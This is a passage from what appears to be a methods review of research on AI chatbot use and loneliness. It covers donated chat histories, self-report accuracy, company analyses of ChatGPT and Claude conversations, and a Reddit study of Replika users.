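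The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on donation and wellbeing follow a joint normal distribution. To work reliably, it also needs a variable that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of λ from the effects of the characteristics used to calculate it.

The Stanford study has no such variable. All five characteristics in the donation equation are also in the wellbeing model, since age, gender, being single and length of use could each affect wellbeing. The model can separate λ from them only because λ is very slightly curved. As the chance of donating rises from 14% to 34%, λ falls from 1.61 to 1.07 and stays within about 0.01 of a straight line in z. The donation equation also leaves out intensity and self-disclosure, two of the best predictors of who donated.

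The corrected result is therefore best read as describing the 237 donors. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of correction for dropouts in their follow-up a year later. A future study could fix the problem by randomly offering some people $10 for their chats and others $30. The amount would affect who donates but, because it was assigned randomly, couldn't depend on how happy people already were.

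### A study in which donors looked like everyone else

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) invited 767 people to upload their records from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, so the researchers knew how much each person used ChatGPT, whether or not they uploaded their Prolific records.

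The 425 people who uploaded their records had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who did not. The groups also differed little in age, gender, ethnicity and country.

This is reassuring about people who drop out between one donation and the next, but it is little evidence about who donates chats in the first place. Only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study (27%) had completed it and donated their histories, so anyone unwilling to share conversations had already been excluded. A list of completed surveys is also much less sensitive than a chat history. The comparison did not include loneliness or wellbeing, on which the Stanford donors differed.

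### How accurately do people report their AI use?

Donated records can show how far people's estimates of their AI use are from their recorded use. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of Chrome browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. The researchers also asked people in the public sample how often they used AI, and the correlation between their answers and their recorded visits was only .329.

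People may be equally bad at remembering whether they have used AI at all. In a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Donated chat histories from 408 other workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, showed that 68% had done so. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have used AI to help with a study.

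Shame doesn't seem to explain most of this gap. When other workers answered in a format that hid their individual responses, the estimate rose only to 14%. Many people may have forgotten using AI, since it helped with just 1% of the donors' submissions. The 68% could also be too high, because donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each and a person counted toward it if the classifier flagged even one, rightly or wrongly.

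People's reports of their use of other digital media also match the records only weakly. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged use, mostly of phones and social media, and found an average correlation of .38. For questionnaires on problematic use, the average correlation with logged use was only .25. The reported average was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct reports by reducing them all by a fixed percentage.

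Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, is more positive, concluding that surveys give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT. But the thesis compared groups and did not link each person's answers to their logs. If Ana reports 10 minutes of use but logs 50, and Ben reports 50 but logs 10, the group averages match even though each person's report is off by 40 minutes.

### What this does to a real link

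Random errors in reported use make its correlation with loneliness look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × validity

If the validity of self-reported use, meaning its correlation with true use, is .329, a true correlation of .20 between AI use and loneliness appears as .20 × .329, or about .07. This assumes that the questionnaire measures loneliness without error, so the observed correlation would be even lower in practice.

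The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is:

people needed = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

The function artanh barely changes small correlations, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the sample. A true correlation of .20 would require these samples:

| Measure of AI use | Validity | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 1.00 | .20 | 190 |
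| Imperfect log | .70 | .14 | 400 |
| Report, if the browser log's own validity is .70 | .47 | .09 | 890 |
| Report, using the average from Parry and colleagues | .38 | .08 | 1,400 |
| Report, using the browser study's figure | .329 | .07 | 1,800 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the browsing history is a perfect measure of use. Someone who mainly uses the ChatGPT phone app could report their use accurately and still have no recorded visits. The third row allows for this by assuming that Chrome records correlate with true use at .70, which makes the validity of people's reports .329 / .70, or .47.

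Weak measurement may also explain a result from the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness depended on how long people had had a ChatGPT account, with longer-term users benefiting more, but not on how much time they said they normally spent on AI each day. People may remember roughly when they signed up but be poor at estimating their daily use. Or length of use may really matter more, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

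Errors that are not random can create a false link as well as hide a real one. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which people's accuracy depended on how much they used their devices and on their wellbeing. Suppose AI use has no connection with loneliness, but lonely people tend to overestimate their use, so the error in reported use correlates with loneliness at .20. If reported use correlates with actual use at .329, it would correlate with loneliness at .20 × √(1 − .329²), or about .19. A larger sample would only make researchers more confident in this false result.

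### Logs have errors of their own

Browsing records often miss part of what people do online. In *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) studied members of commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy who had agreed to be tracked. More than 70% of them also went online with a device or browser that the researchers didn't track. In simulations, these gaps often biased estimates of media use substantially. Pew Research Center (2025) acknowledges similar gaps in its study of how people encounter AI online, which covered web browsers on registered devices but not other apps.

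A ChatGPT account export covers every device where a person uses that account, but not their use of other AI services. Among the 408 donors in the Prolific study, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month.

In *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024) tested logs without assuming they were correct. About 1,800 German adults answered questions in different formats about five phone activities, and a tracking app recorded the same activities. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in each measure reflected the behaviour common to all the measures.

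On average, only about 35% did. Logs usually did better than survey questions, but they did poorly for text messages and photos. For many activities, the survey answers and the logs hardly correlated. The method assumes that both capture the same thing, but Cernat and colleagues doubt that they always do. A survey may measure how much people feel they use their phones.

A log can also be consistently wrong. Bosch (2023) found that web-tracking measures of media exposure had low validity but very high reliability. For example, a tracker that misses a participant's phone every week will give steady figures for that person, which can be mistaken for accurate ones.

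Researchers also have to decide what counts as time spent with AI. In the data from Karnam and colleagues, the average ChatGPT conversation had six exchanges and lasted 16.6 hours, which must include the time before people returned to an old conversation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports sessions of 13 minutes on average. A study that estimated hours of AI use from the length of whole conversations would get a figure that is far too high.

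Logs also tend to come from fewer people. Only about 30% of the members invited by the German panel agreed to tracking. On the figures in the table, a survey of 1,131 people with a validity of .38 could detect a true correlation as small as about .22 if its errors were random, while logs from 237 people with a validity of .70 could detect one as small as about .26. The main advantage of logs is that their errors are less likely to depend on how people feel when they fill in a form. Researchers can get some of the benefits of both methods by surveying everyone, collecting logs from a subgroup, and using the subgroup to estimate the errors in everyone else's answers.

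### Other people in the transcript

Donors can consent for themselves but not for the people they write about. If Ruth donates Wednesday's conversation, researchers receive an account of her former partner's behaviour, and perhaps of his health or affairs. He doesn't know the file exists, so he can't ask anyone to delete it. Replacing his name helps, but a friend who read about the break-up, the climbing and the new city could still recognise them both.

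Letting donors delete passages gives them some control, but reviewing every message takes time. The Stanford donors shared an average of almost 2,000 messages each, which would take nearly three hours to check at five seconds per message. Software could find names, phone numbers and addresses first, leaving donors to review the rest. People will tend to delete their most intimate messages, so researchers should at least record how much each person removed.

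Zhang and colleagues processed the raw chats on their own server and used an AI model to paraphrase every example they published. They then sent summaries of the sessions to OpenAI's GPT-4o for classification. A summary reveals less than a transcript, but it can still describe abuse or suicidal thoughts. In one published summary, a user recounts making and selling methamphetamine. The account may be fiction, but if it is true, the original text is evidence of a crime. Karnam and colleagues also used GPT-4o, but this seems less of a concern for ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI already had them.

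Combining donated datasets also risks linking records in ways that donors don't expect. When Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked people for their Prolific records, the consent form said that a code might link their responses to "prior research records", but not that these included their ChatGPT histories. Some people might have refused if the form had said so.

A safer design would run the classifier on the donor's own device and upload only the results, such as each session's date, length and whether it concerned loneliness. Ruth's former partner would then appear in the data only as part of a count. Researchers could no longer correct bad labels or study the text for new questions, so they would need a smaller group of volunteers to share redacted conversations for checking. By labeling a few hundred of these sessions, they could estimate, for example, how often the classifier mistakes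 a story about a lonely character for the user's own loneliness.

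## Company analyses of ChatGPT and Claude conversations

AI companies already hold their users' conversations, so they can analyse millions of chats without asking anyone to donate them. This avoids the bias in who chooses to donate, and users have little reason to change what they type because they haven't volunteered for a study. Outside researchers usually have to take the results on trust.

OpenAI published an analysis of emotional conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, alongside its four-week trial with MIT. A year later Anthropic, which makes Claude, let three outside groups investigate their own questions about its users' conversations.

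### Scoring conversations that nobody reads

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Once someone qualified as a power user, the researchers kept classifying that person's conversations until the study ended.

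To score a conversation, a language model first answered five broad questions about it, such as whether it contained language suggesting loneliness. When an answer was "yes", the model then answered more specific questions from a set of 20. Twelve of these concerned the user (such as whether they preferred the chatbot to people for emotional discussions), six concerned the chatbot (such as whether it called the user "honey"), and two concerned exchanges between them. The model was instructed to ignore the content of any story that the user wanted help writing.

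Skipping the specific questions saves computing time, but each stage misses some relevant conversations. If the broad questions catch 80% of the relevant conversations and a specific question catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch only 72%.

OpenAI kept the labels for this study but not the text, and none of its staff read the conversations. This protects users, but nobody could check the labels against what people had said. The researchers had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and they regard the results as describing general patterns rather than giving a precise account of any one conversation.

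They also looked into a problem that affected the labels on children's typing too. In the trial with MIT, one positive message was enough to label a whole conversation, which inflated the scores of long ones. Their correction is the chance that at least one of K randomly chosen messages would be positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of messages, m is the number of positive ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one positive message out of 40 and K = 10, the score is 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else, but the overall pattern stayed the same. For the three million ordinary conversations, the model judged each conversation as a whole, which should weaken this bias.

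### The heaviest users

Power users triggered every classifier for emotional conversation more often than the random sample did, and some of them more than twice as often. But among roughly 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide the people of most concern, as it would with children's minutes of AI use.

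The researchers also surveyed users with an 11-question pop-up and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group held these views. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so the survey missed anyone who never used the site. It may have missed some voice users for this reason, because voice mode was at first available only on phones.

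The researchers used account numbers to match survey answers to classifier labels for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to it. This suggests that the labels pick up something real, but the check is not fully independent because the affection classifier gives "You're a great friend" as an example of what to look for.

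The survey included no loneliness scale and no count of social contacts. Phang and colleagues write that heavy use was associated with lower perceived socialising in both of their studies. On the ordinary platform, though, they came closest to measuring this by asking how comfortable people found ChatGPT compared with face-to-face contact, and whether it had changed their desire to interact with others. That desire can stay the same even when people spend less time with others.

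The researchers used the records to follow people for three months. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. The share was flat or trended down for most of these users and trended up for a small group.

The falling lines are not very reassuring, because regression to the mean could explain them. People entered the group on days of exceptionally heavy use, when their chats may also have been unusually emotional. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting people this way could bias the results. This selection also leaves out the weeks in which someone became a heavy user, when any harm might have begun. The rising lines are hard to interpret too, since some would rise by chance, and the researchers knew nothing about events in people's lives.

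Companies can also misjudge their own features from usage records. In an early sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice chats triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text chats did. When the trial assigned voice or text at random, there was no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

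### How Anthropic Insights works

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All three used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly known as Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as "What kind of guidance does this person want?"
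2. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers every question about it.
3. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group.
4. The software drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts.
5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining groups, then send the researchers the descriptions and counts.

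If the sample included Ruth's Wednesday chat, Claude might label it "comfort after a break-up". The researchers would learn only that, say, 1,900 conversations were grouped under "support with relationship problems".

Each team received results from a different sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary Claude chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool. The samples excluded business accounts.

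The teams chose their own questions and were free to publish unflattering findings. Anthropic could intervene only to protect privacy, confidential information or accuracy, or to withhold details that would help people misuse Claude. It redacted or removed about 3% of the Oxford team's groups of conversations, which contained just under 4% of the conversations. But Anthropic picked the teams, partly because it already knew and trusted them, so the arrangement is less independent than one in which any qualified researcher can apply.

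### Oxford's questions about feelings

Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic summarised the early results when it announced the pilot. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. They engaged more intellectually when its replies were eccentric and appeared satisfied when it gave straightforward help. The lab also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

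These links could run in either direction, since a cheerful user may draw warmer replies. They may also come partly from shared-method bias. Claude rated both its own side of the conversation and the user's, so a pleasant exchange could lead it to rate both favourably.

Nobody has tested how well Claude judges users' feelings for this purpose. When Anthropic first checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group, but that check covered only topics. Anthropic warns against citing the figure for judgements about emotions. Feelings are probably harder to judge, because many people get their answer and leave without saying how they feel.

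Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading. It has not said what was wrong with the wording, but its guidance to researchers shows how this can happen. If a question assumes that every conversation reveals the user's attitude to running, Claude will find one, and may decide that a person who asks for book recommendations dislikes running. Similarly, if asked "How does this user express loneliness?", Claude could treat Ruth's request for help with a spreadsheet as a sign that she has no colleagues to ask. Letting Claude answer "nothing notable" would prevent much of this.

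Researchers never see the conversations, so they can't catch such mistakes by reading them. Anthropic therefore had the teams test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude's users.

Descriptions of the groups also tend to exaggerate problems, partly because Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations will also group them differently. Anthropic recommends using multiple-choice questions to estimate how common something is, and using the groups only to understand what each answer covers.

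### Trying to identify the users

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the results it planned to publish. It gave them two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with more available, and a description of the harms the system should prevent. These harms included linking a named person to a conversation and learning something sensitive about a small, recognisable group.

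The specialists couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project because Claude's description of the group repeated distinctive phrases from the software. The link revealed nothing about any person, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

This is good evidence that the published results are safe, though one team's failure over two weeks cannot prove it. The test did not cover the conversations Anthropic stores, which a hacker or a court order could still expose. Anthropic limited the Claude Code sample to people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but describes no similar step for the ordinary chats.

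Readers can also sometimes infer a small count that the software hides. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the software hides the last category, anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person.

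A larger minimum group size protects people's privacy better but hides rare problems. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 contains a particular sign of severe isolation, a sample of 250,000 conversations would include about 25 such conversations. If a group needs at least 50 accounts, the results would either leave these conversations out or merge them into a broader group.

### A new sample for every study

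Because Anthropic drew a new random sample for each study in the pilot, the researchers could not follow anyone over time. If, for example, the share of conversations expressing loneliness rose from 2% in April to 3% in October, they could not tell whether Claude's users had become lonelier, more lonely people had started using it, or the same lonely people were chatting more often.

The separate samples also help protect privacy by making it harder to combine details about one person from several studies. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the risks if it allowed research that followed people over time. OpenAI's analysis shows that a company can follow people without anyone reading their chats, but it has to attach labels such as "loneliness" to individual accounts. A leak of those labels would do far more harm than a leak of group totals. A company could reduce the risk by calculating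 each person's change in score on its own servers, deleting the individual labels, and releasing only the number of people whose scores rose or fell.

Distress expressed in a chat does not measure a user's life outside it. A user might stop mentioning loneliness to a chatbot because they have made friends or because they have given up on discussing it. They might also feel lonely for months but ask the chatbot only about spreadsheets.

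Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI. They report that 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and cite an analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A classifier for lonely language would probably have found little in the participants' chats. Yet the two-week break reduced loneliness, and two weeks after it ended, that group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. If AI affects loneliness by replacing requests to colleagues and friends, analyses of chat logs can miss the effect because the logs don't record the conversations that AI replaced.

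Companies can learn more by combining usage records with surveys. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026), a separate study that did this, reports that how people approached AI was more closely related to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage. Time spent on the Claude chatbot had almost no relationship with any of four wellbeing scores. People who described their use as deliberate rather than habitual tended to rate their relationships higher (r = .29).

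That contrast partly reflects a difference in measurement. The same people reported both their deliberate use and their satisfaction with relationships, so shared-method bias could account for part of that link. Time spent came from logs, which avoid this bias but could hide a real link because they miss any use of ChatGPT or other services.

Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that relationship scores did not change significantly over the six months. Scores for people's sense of their own capability fell slightly but significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, so the survey could probably have detected a similar change in relationship scores if they were about as variable. But 72% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and there was no comparison group that didn't use Claude. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using an established scale, so the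 scores are hard to compare with those from other studies of loneliness.

### Why most alarms for a rare problem can be false

Companies often want to find rare signs of serious distress. Even an accurate classifier will then flag mostly the wrong people. Take an illustrative sign that is present in 0.15% of users, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the sign whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the sign whom it leaves unflagged. Among a million users, the results would be:

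| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Sign absent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, have the sign. A company could offer all of them a helpline number with little harm to the other 88%, but locking their accounts or calling the police would do those users a great deal of harm.

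The flagged share is also a poor estimate of how common the sign is. It comes to 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the formula gives back 0.15%. But if the true specificity is 99% and the researchers believe it is 98.9%, they would estimate 0.04%, and if they believe it is 99.1%, they would estimate 0.26%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would need to check the classifier on about 38,000 cases without the sign, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

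A second classifier could help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, about 92% of the people flagged by both would have the sign. But two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as confusing fiction with real life.

Published rates can be even lower than the one in this example. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often AI undermines people's judgement. Tech Digest reports that one in 1,300 (about 0.08%) showed signs of "reality distortion". If that is the share the classifier flagged, its specificity must have been at least 99.92%, because false positives can't outnumber the flagged conversations. Even with specificity that high, the rate alone doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,150 flagged conversations were real cases.

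### What company reports leave out

Classifiers can only find distress in the conversations that companies choose to analyse. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, argues that company reports give a selective picture. It combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that these datasets contain 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate the companies' figures.

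According to the design company ZURB, Anthropic's filtering method removed 48% of the conversations when the researchers applied it to their data. The removed conversations were more likely to concern health, relationships and adult topics. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) similarly faults recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic for not mentioning erotic conversations, though the companies may have counted them under a broader heading.

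The 48% figure applies to the Observatory's data, and the filter could remove a quite different share of Claude's own traffic. If it removed 80% of personal conversations and 10% of the rest, it would remove 48% of a dataset in which 54% of conversations were personal, but only 24% of traffic in which 20% were. The published results could still be badly wrong, because personal conversations would make up about 5% of the remaining traffic instead of 20%.

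The Observatory's data have weaknesses too. They average about five conversations per user, too few to show much about how anyone's use changes over time, and fewer than 500 per model. People who agree to share their chats may avoid their most private subjects, so the data may also understate sensitive use. None of the conversations are from 2026.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the Observatory directly. In its announcement of the pilot, it acknowledged that companies' analyses often address the companies' own questions, but argued that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. Both points are fair. Some company reports do cover sensitive subjects. OpenAI's classifiers covered pet names and romantic titles, and Anthropic has used a sample of a million conversations to study the personal guidance people seek from Claude, including advice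 about relationships.

Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the share of conversations its filter removes from each broad topic. These figures would identify nobody and would let researchers estimate how much its reports understate personal use.

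## Reddit posts before and after people start using AI companions

A company's records begin when a person first uses its chatbot, but that person's posts on Reddit, a website of public discussion forums, can go back years. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, compared what people wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted about Replika. Relative to similar Reddit users, their language showed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts, but also more focus on other people. Most of the gap in loneliness arose because lonely language fell in the comparison groups while hardly changing among Replika users.

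### Who counted as a user, and from when

The researchers found Replika users through seven forums about the app, such as r/replika and r/ILoveMyReplika. They treated each person's first post or comment there as the start of companion use, and collected everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

The 2025 version of the paper had two comparison groups: 13,016 people who posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and 10,055 people who posted in r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals, or r/movies. The published version added 13,383 people from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The r/aww and r/movies posters had no start date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date, spread over the calendar in the same way as the Replika users' dates. News that affected everyone on Reddit should therefore have affected these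 posters and the Replika users about equally.

The date of someone's first post about Replika is a poor guide to when they started using it. If someone downloads the app in March but first posts about it in September, after a break-up, six months of use are counted in their "before" year. Others might post out of curiosity and never install it. The study has no data on how much anyone used Replika, or whether they used it at all.

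The researchers used classifiers to estimate the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They used word lists to track grief, emotion and interpersonal focus, and also counted posts, active days and replies to others.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

People who join a Replika forum may differ from film fans in many ways. To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each person's *propensity score*, the chance that someone with the same earlier posting activity and other visible traits would be a Replika user. They sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared Replika users with others in the same band. The groups may still differ in traits that the researchers can't see.

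They also used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among users:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Here are four invented figures for lonely posts per 1,000:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 14 | 14 |
| Matched comparison group | 12 | 6 |

Replika users wrote 14 lonely posts per 1,000 both before and after they started using it, while the comparison group's rate fell from 12 to 6. The estimated effect is therefore (14 − 14) − (6 − 12) = 6 extra lonely posts per 1,000. The groups can start at different levels because the method compares only changes. But it assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Replika, the users' rate would also have fallen by 6, to 8. If it would have stayed at 14 anyway, Replika had no effect.

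The same figures can be compared as a ratio. Lonely posts stayed at 100% of their earlier level among users and fell to 50% in the comparison group, so Replika appears to double them. This comparison assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same percentage.

Nobody can observe what users would have written without Replika, so the researchers compared the groups over the year before the start date and saw no systematic divergence. This is somewhat reassuring, but they judged smoothed curves by eye and could have missed a decline in the last few weeks before someone joined.

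### The size of the changes

The table shows the main results from the 2025 version. Asterisks mark gaps that were significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Measure | Change, Replika users | Change, voice-assistant users | Change, animal and film fans | Gap with voice-assistant users | Gap with animal and film fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −47% | −30% | +106%* | +63%* |
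| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −10% | −17% | +28%* | +38%* |
| Depression | +8% | +18% | −4% | −5% | +15%* |
| Anxiety | +2% | +33% | −6% | −20%* | +10% |
| Stress | +8% | +11% | +2% | −1% | +10%* |
| Emotional intensity of grief language | +21% | +4% | +16% | +18%* | +8%* |
| Interpersonal focus | +10% | −3% | −4% | +13%* | +13%* |
| Posts per day | +79% | +25% | +83% | +33%* | −3% |

The paper calls the figures in the first three columns mean differences, but they match the published gaps only if read as proportional changes. For example, the ratio for interpersonal focus is 1.10 / 0.97 = 1.13, or 13% more.

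The 106% gap in lonely language corresponds to a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.58. This seems to be in percentage points, which would mean about one extra lonely post in 170. The gap was only 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, if we picked one Replika user and one voice-assistant user at random, the Replika user would show the larger increase about 55% of the time.

The result for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because language about them rose among Replika users in absolute terms as well as relative to both comparison groups. The estimated increase was 0.95 percentage points relative to voice-assistant users and 0.61 relative to the animal and film fans.

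The two methods gave different results for depression. The matched analysis found 5% less depressive language among AI companion users than among voice-assistant users, which was not significant, while difference-in-differences found a significant rise of 1.83 percentage points relative to the same comparison group. The second method used daily figures, and its published equation has no term for the individual person. A person's figures tend to be similar from day to day, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, the method would make small effects look more certain than they are.

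### When the comparison group moves more than the users

Among voice-assistant users, lonely language fell by almost half and anxious language rose by a third. Neither change has an obvious connection with Alexa. Changes this large make it hard to believe that Replika users would have changed in the same way without Replika.

Matching itself could have caused the fall in loneliness among film fans. For example, Replika users might normally write 14 lonely posts per 1,000 and film fans 6. Researchers looking for film fans who resemble Replika users may choose those who wrote 12 in an unusually lonely year. The next year, these film fans would return to 6 while the Replika users stayed at 14. Regression to the mean alone would then produce the figures in the invented table. This could happen if the researchers matched people on lonely language or on anything related to it.

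### Other reasons the language might change

People may turn to a companion because their lives are getting worse. The interviews support this. Many of the 18 people interviewed in the published version said they started during a lonely period or when they had little other support, and one had modelled a chatbot girlfriend on a partner who had died. A small number of such people could produce the result. If one in ten Replika users had a crisis around the time they joined that the comparison group did not, and it raised the lonely share of their posts by six percentage points, the average across all users would rise by 0.6 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out life events as an explanation.

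People may also post about a companion because something has gone wrong with it. In February 2023, during the period the study covers, Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts in a Replika forum rose from 13% in the month before to 38% in the month after. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that posts mentioning mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. A long-standing user whose first post about their companion was a protest that month would count as a new user in the Aalto study, with a start date around the day the companion changed. The placebo dates can't correct for an event that affected only Replika users.

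Posting in companion forums could change people's language even if using the companion did not. By definition, nobody posted in a Replika forum during their "before" year. If 5% of a user's later posts were in those forums, and the classifier flagged 12% of them as lonely compared with 1% elsewhere, the overall share of posts flagged as lonely would rise by 0.55 percentage points, nearly the whole published effect. *Understanding user communication around loneliness on online forums* examined whether people write differently in each forum by comparing the same users' posts in r/Lonely, r/AskReddit and r/depression.

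A higher interpersonal focus score may not mean more contact with people. Measures with this name usually count personal pronouns, so "she remembered my birthday" would raise the score even if "she" is a Replika chatbot.

Finally, Replika users may have become more open about their feelings. Someone who gets used to confiding in a chatbot may start to admit on Reddit to loneliness they had felt for years. That could be a benefit, although it is a less comfortable explanation for the rise in suicidal language. General openness should raise every kind of emotional language, which roughly fits the comparison with animal and film fans but not the one with voice-assistant users, because Replika users' anxious language fell relative to theirs.

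Three further checks would help: leaving out all posts in the Replika forums, excluding people who first posted around February 2023, and repeating the analysis with a false start date six months before the real one. If the analysis also found an "effect" at the false date, the groups were already diverging before companion use began. Random assignment, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, would be better still.

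The study is reasonable evidence that people who join Replika forums go on to express more loneliness and suicidal thinking than similar Reddit users, but weak evidence that Replika is the cause. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

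One advantage of this method over the companion experiments is that people wrote their posts without knowing about the study, which rules out demand effects and reactivity to it. But they may have exaggerated or held back because they were writing for other Reddit users.

### Does lonely language show that someone is lonely?

The loneliness classifier was right about 90% of the time on posts that people had labelled, but the researchers did not test it against the writers' own loneliness scores. The 18 interviewees filled in a three-item UCLA scale, but the paper does not compare their answers with anything they had posted.

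The labelled posts came from *Many Ways to Be Lonely* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Three readers judged whether each post expressed loneliness, and the majority decided its label. The final set had about 3,000 lonely and 3,000 non-lonely posts. Most of the posts considered for the lonely half came from forums about loneliness, while the non-lonely half came from forums for students and young adults and contained no words such as "alone" or "isolated". A classifier could therefore do well on this test by distinguishing posts about loneliness from posts about other topics, such as exams. Ordinary Reddit comments are harder to classify because they can use these words without expressing loneliness, as in "I watched it alone and loved it".

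Taken together, the published results suggest that the classifier flagged only about 1.2% of posts. If it wrongly flagged one post in 200, those errors would make up about 40% of all flags. With so few posts flagged, a small shift in what people wrote about could also look like a change in loneliness.

In *Analyzing Trends of Loneliness Through Large-Scale Analysis of Social Media Postings*, Mazuz and Yom-Tov (2020) came a little closer to a loneliness score. They asked seven online workers to fill in a short UCLA loneliness scale as if they had written each of 236 Reddit posts. The scores still measure how lonely a post sounds to a stranger.

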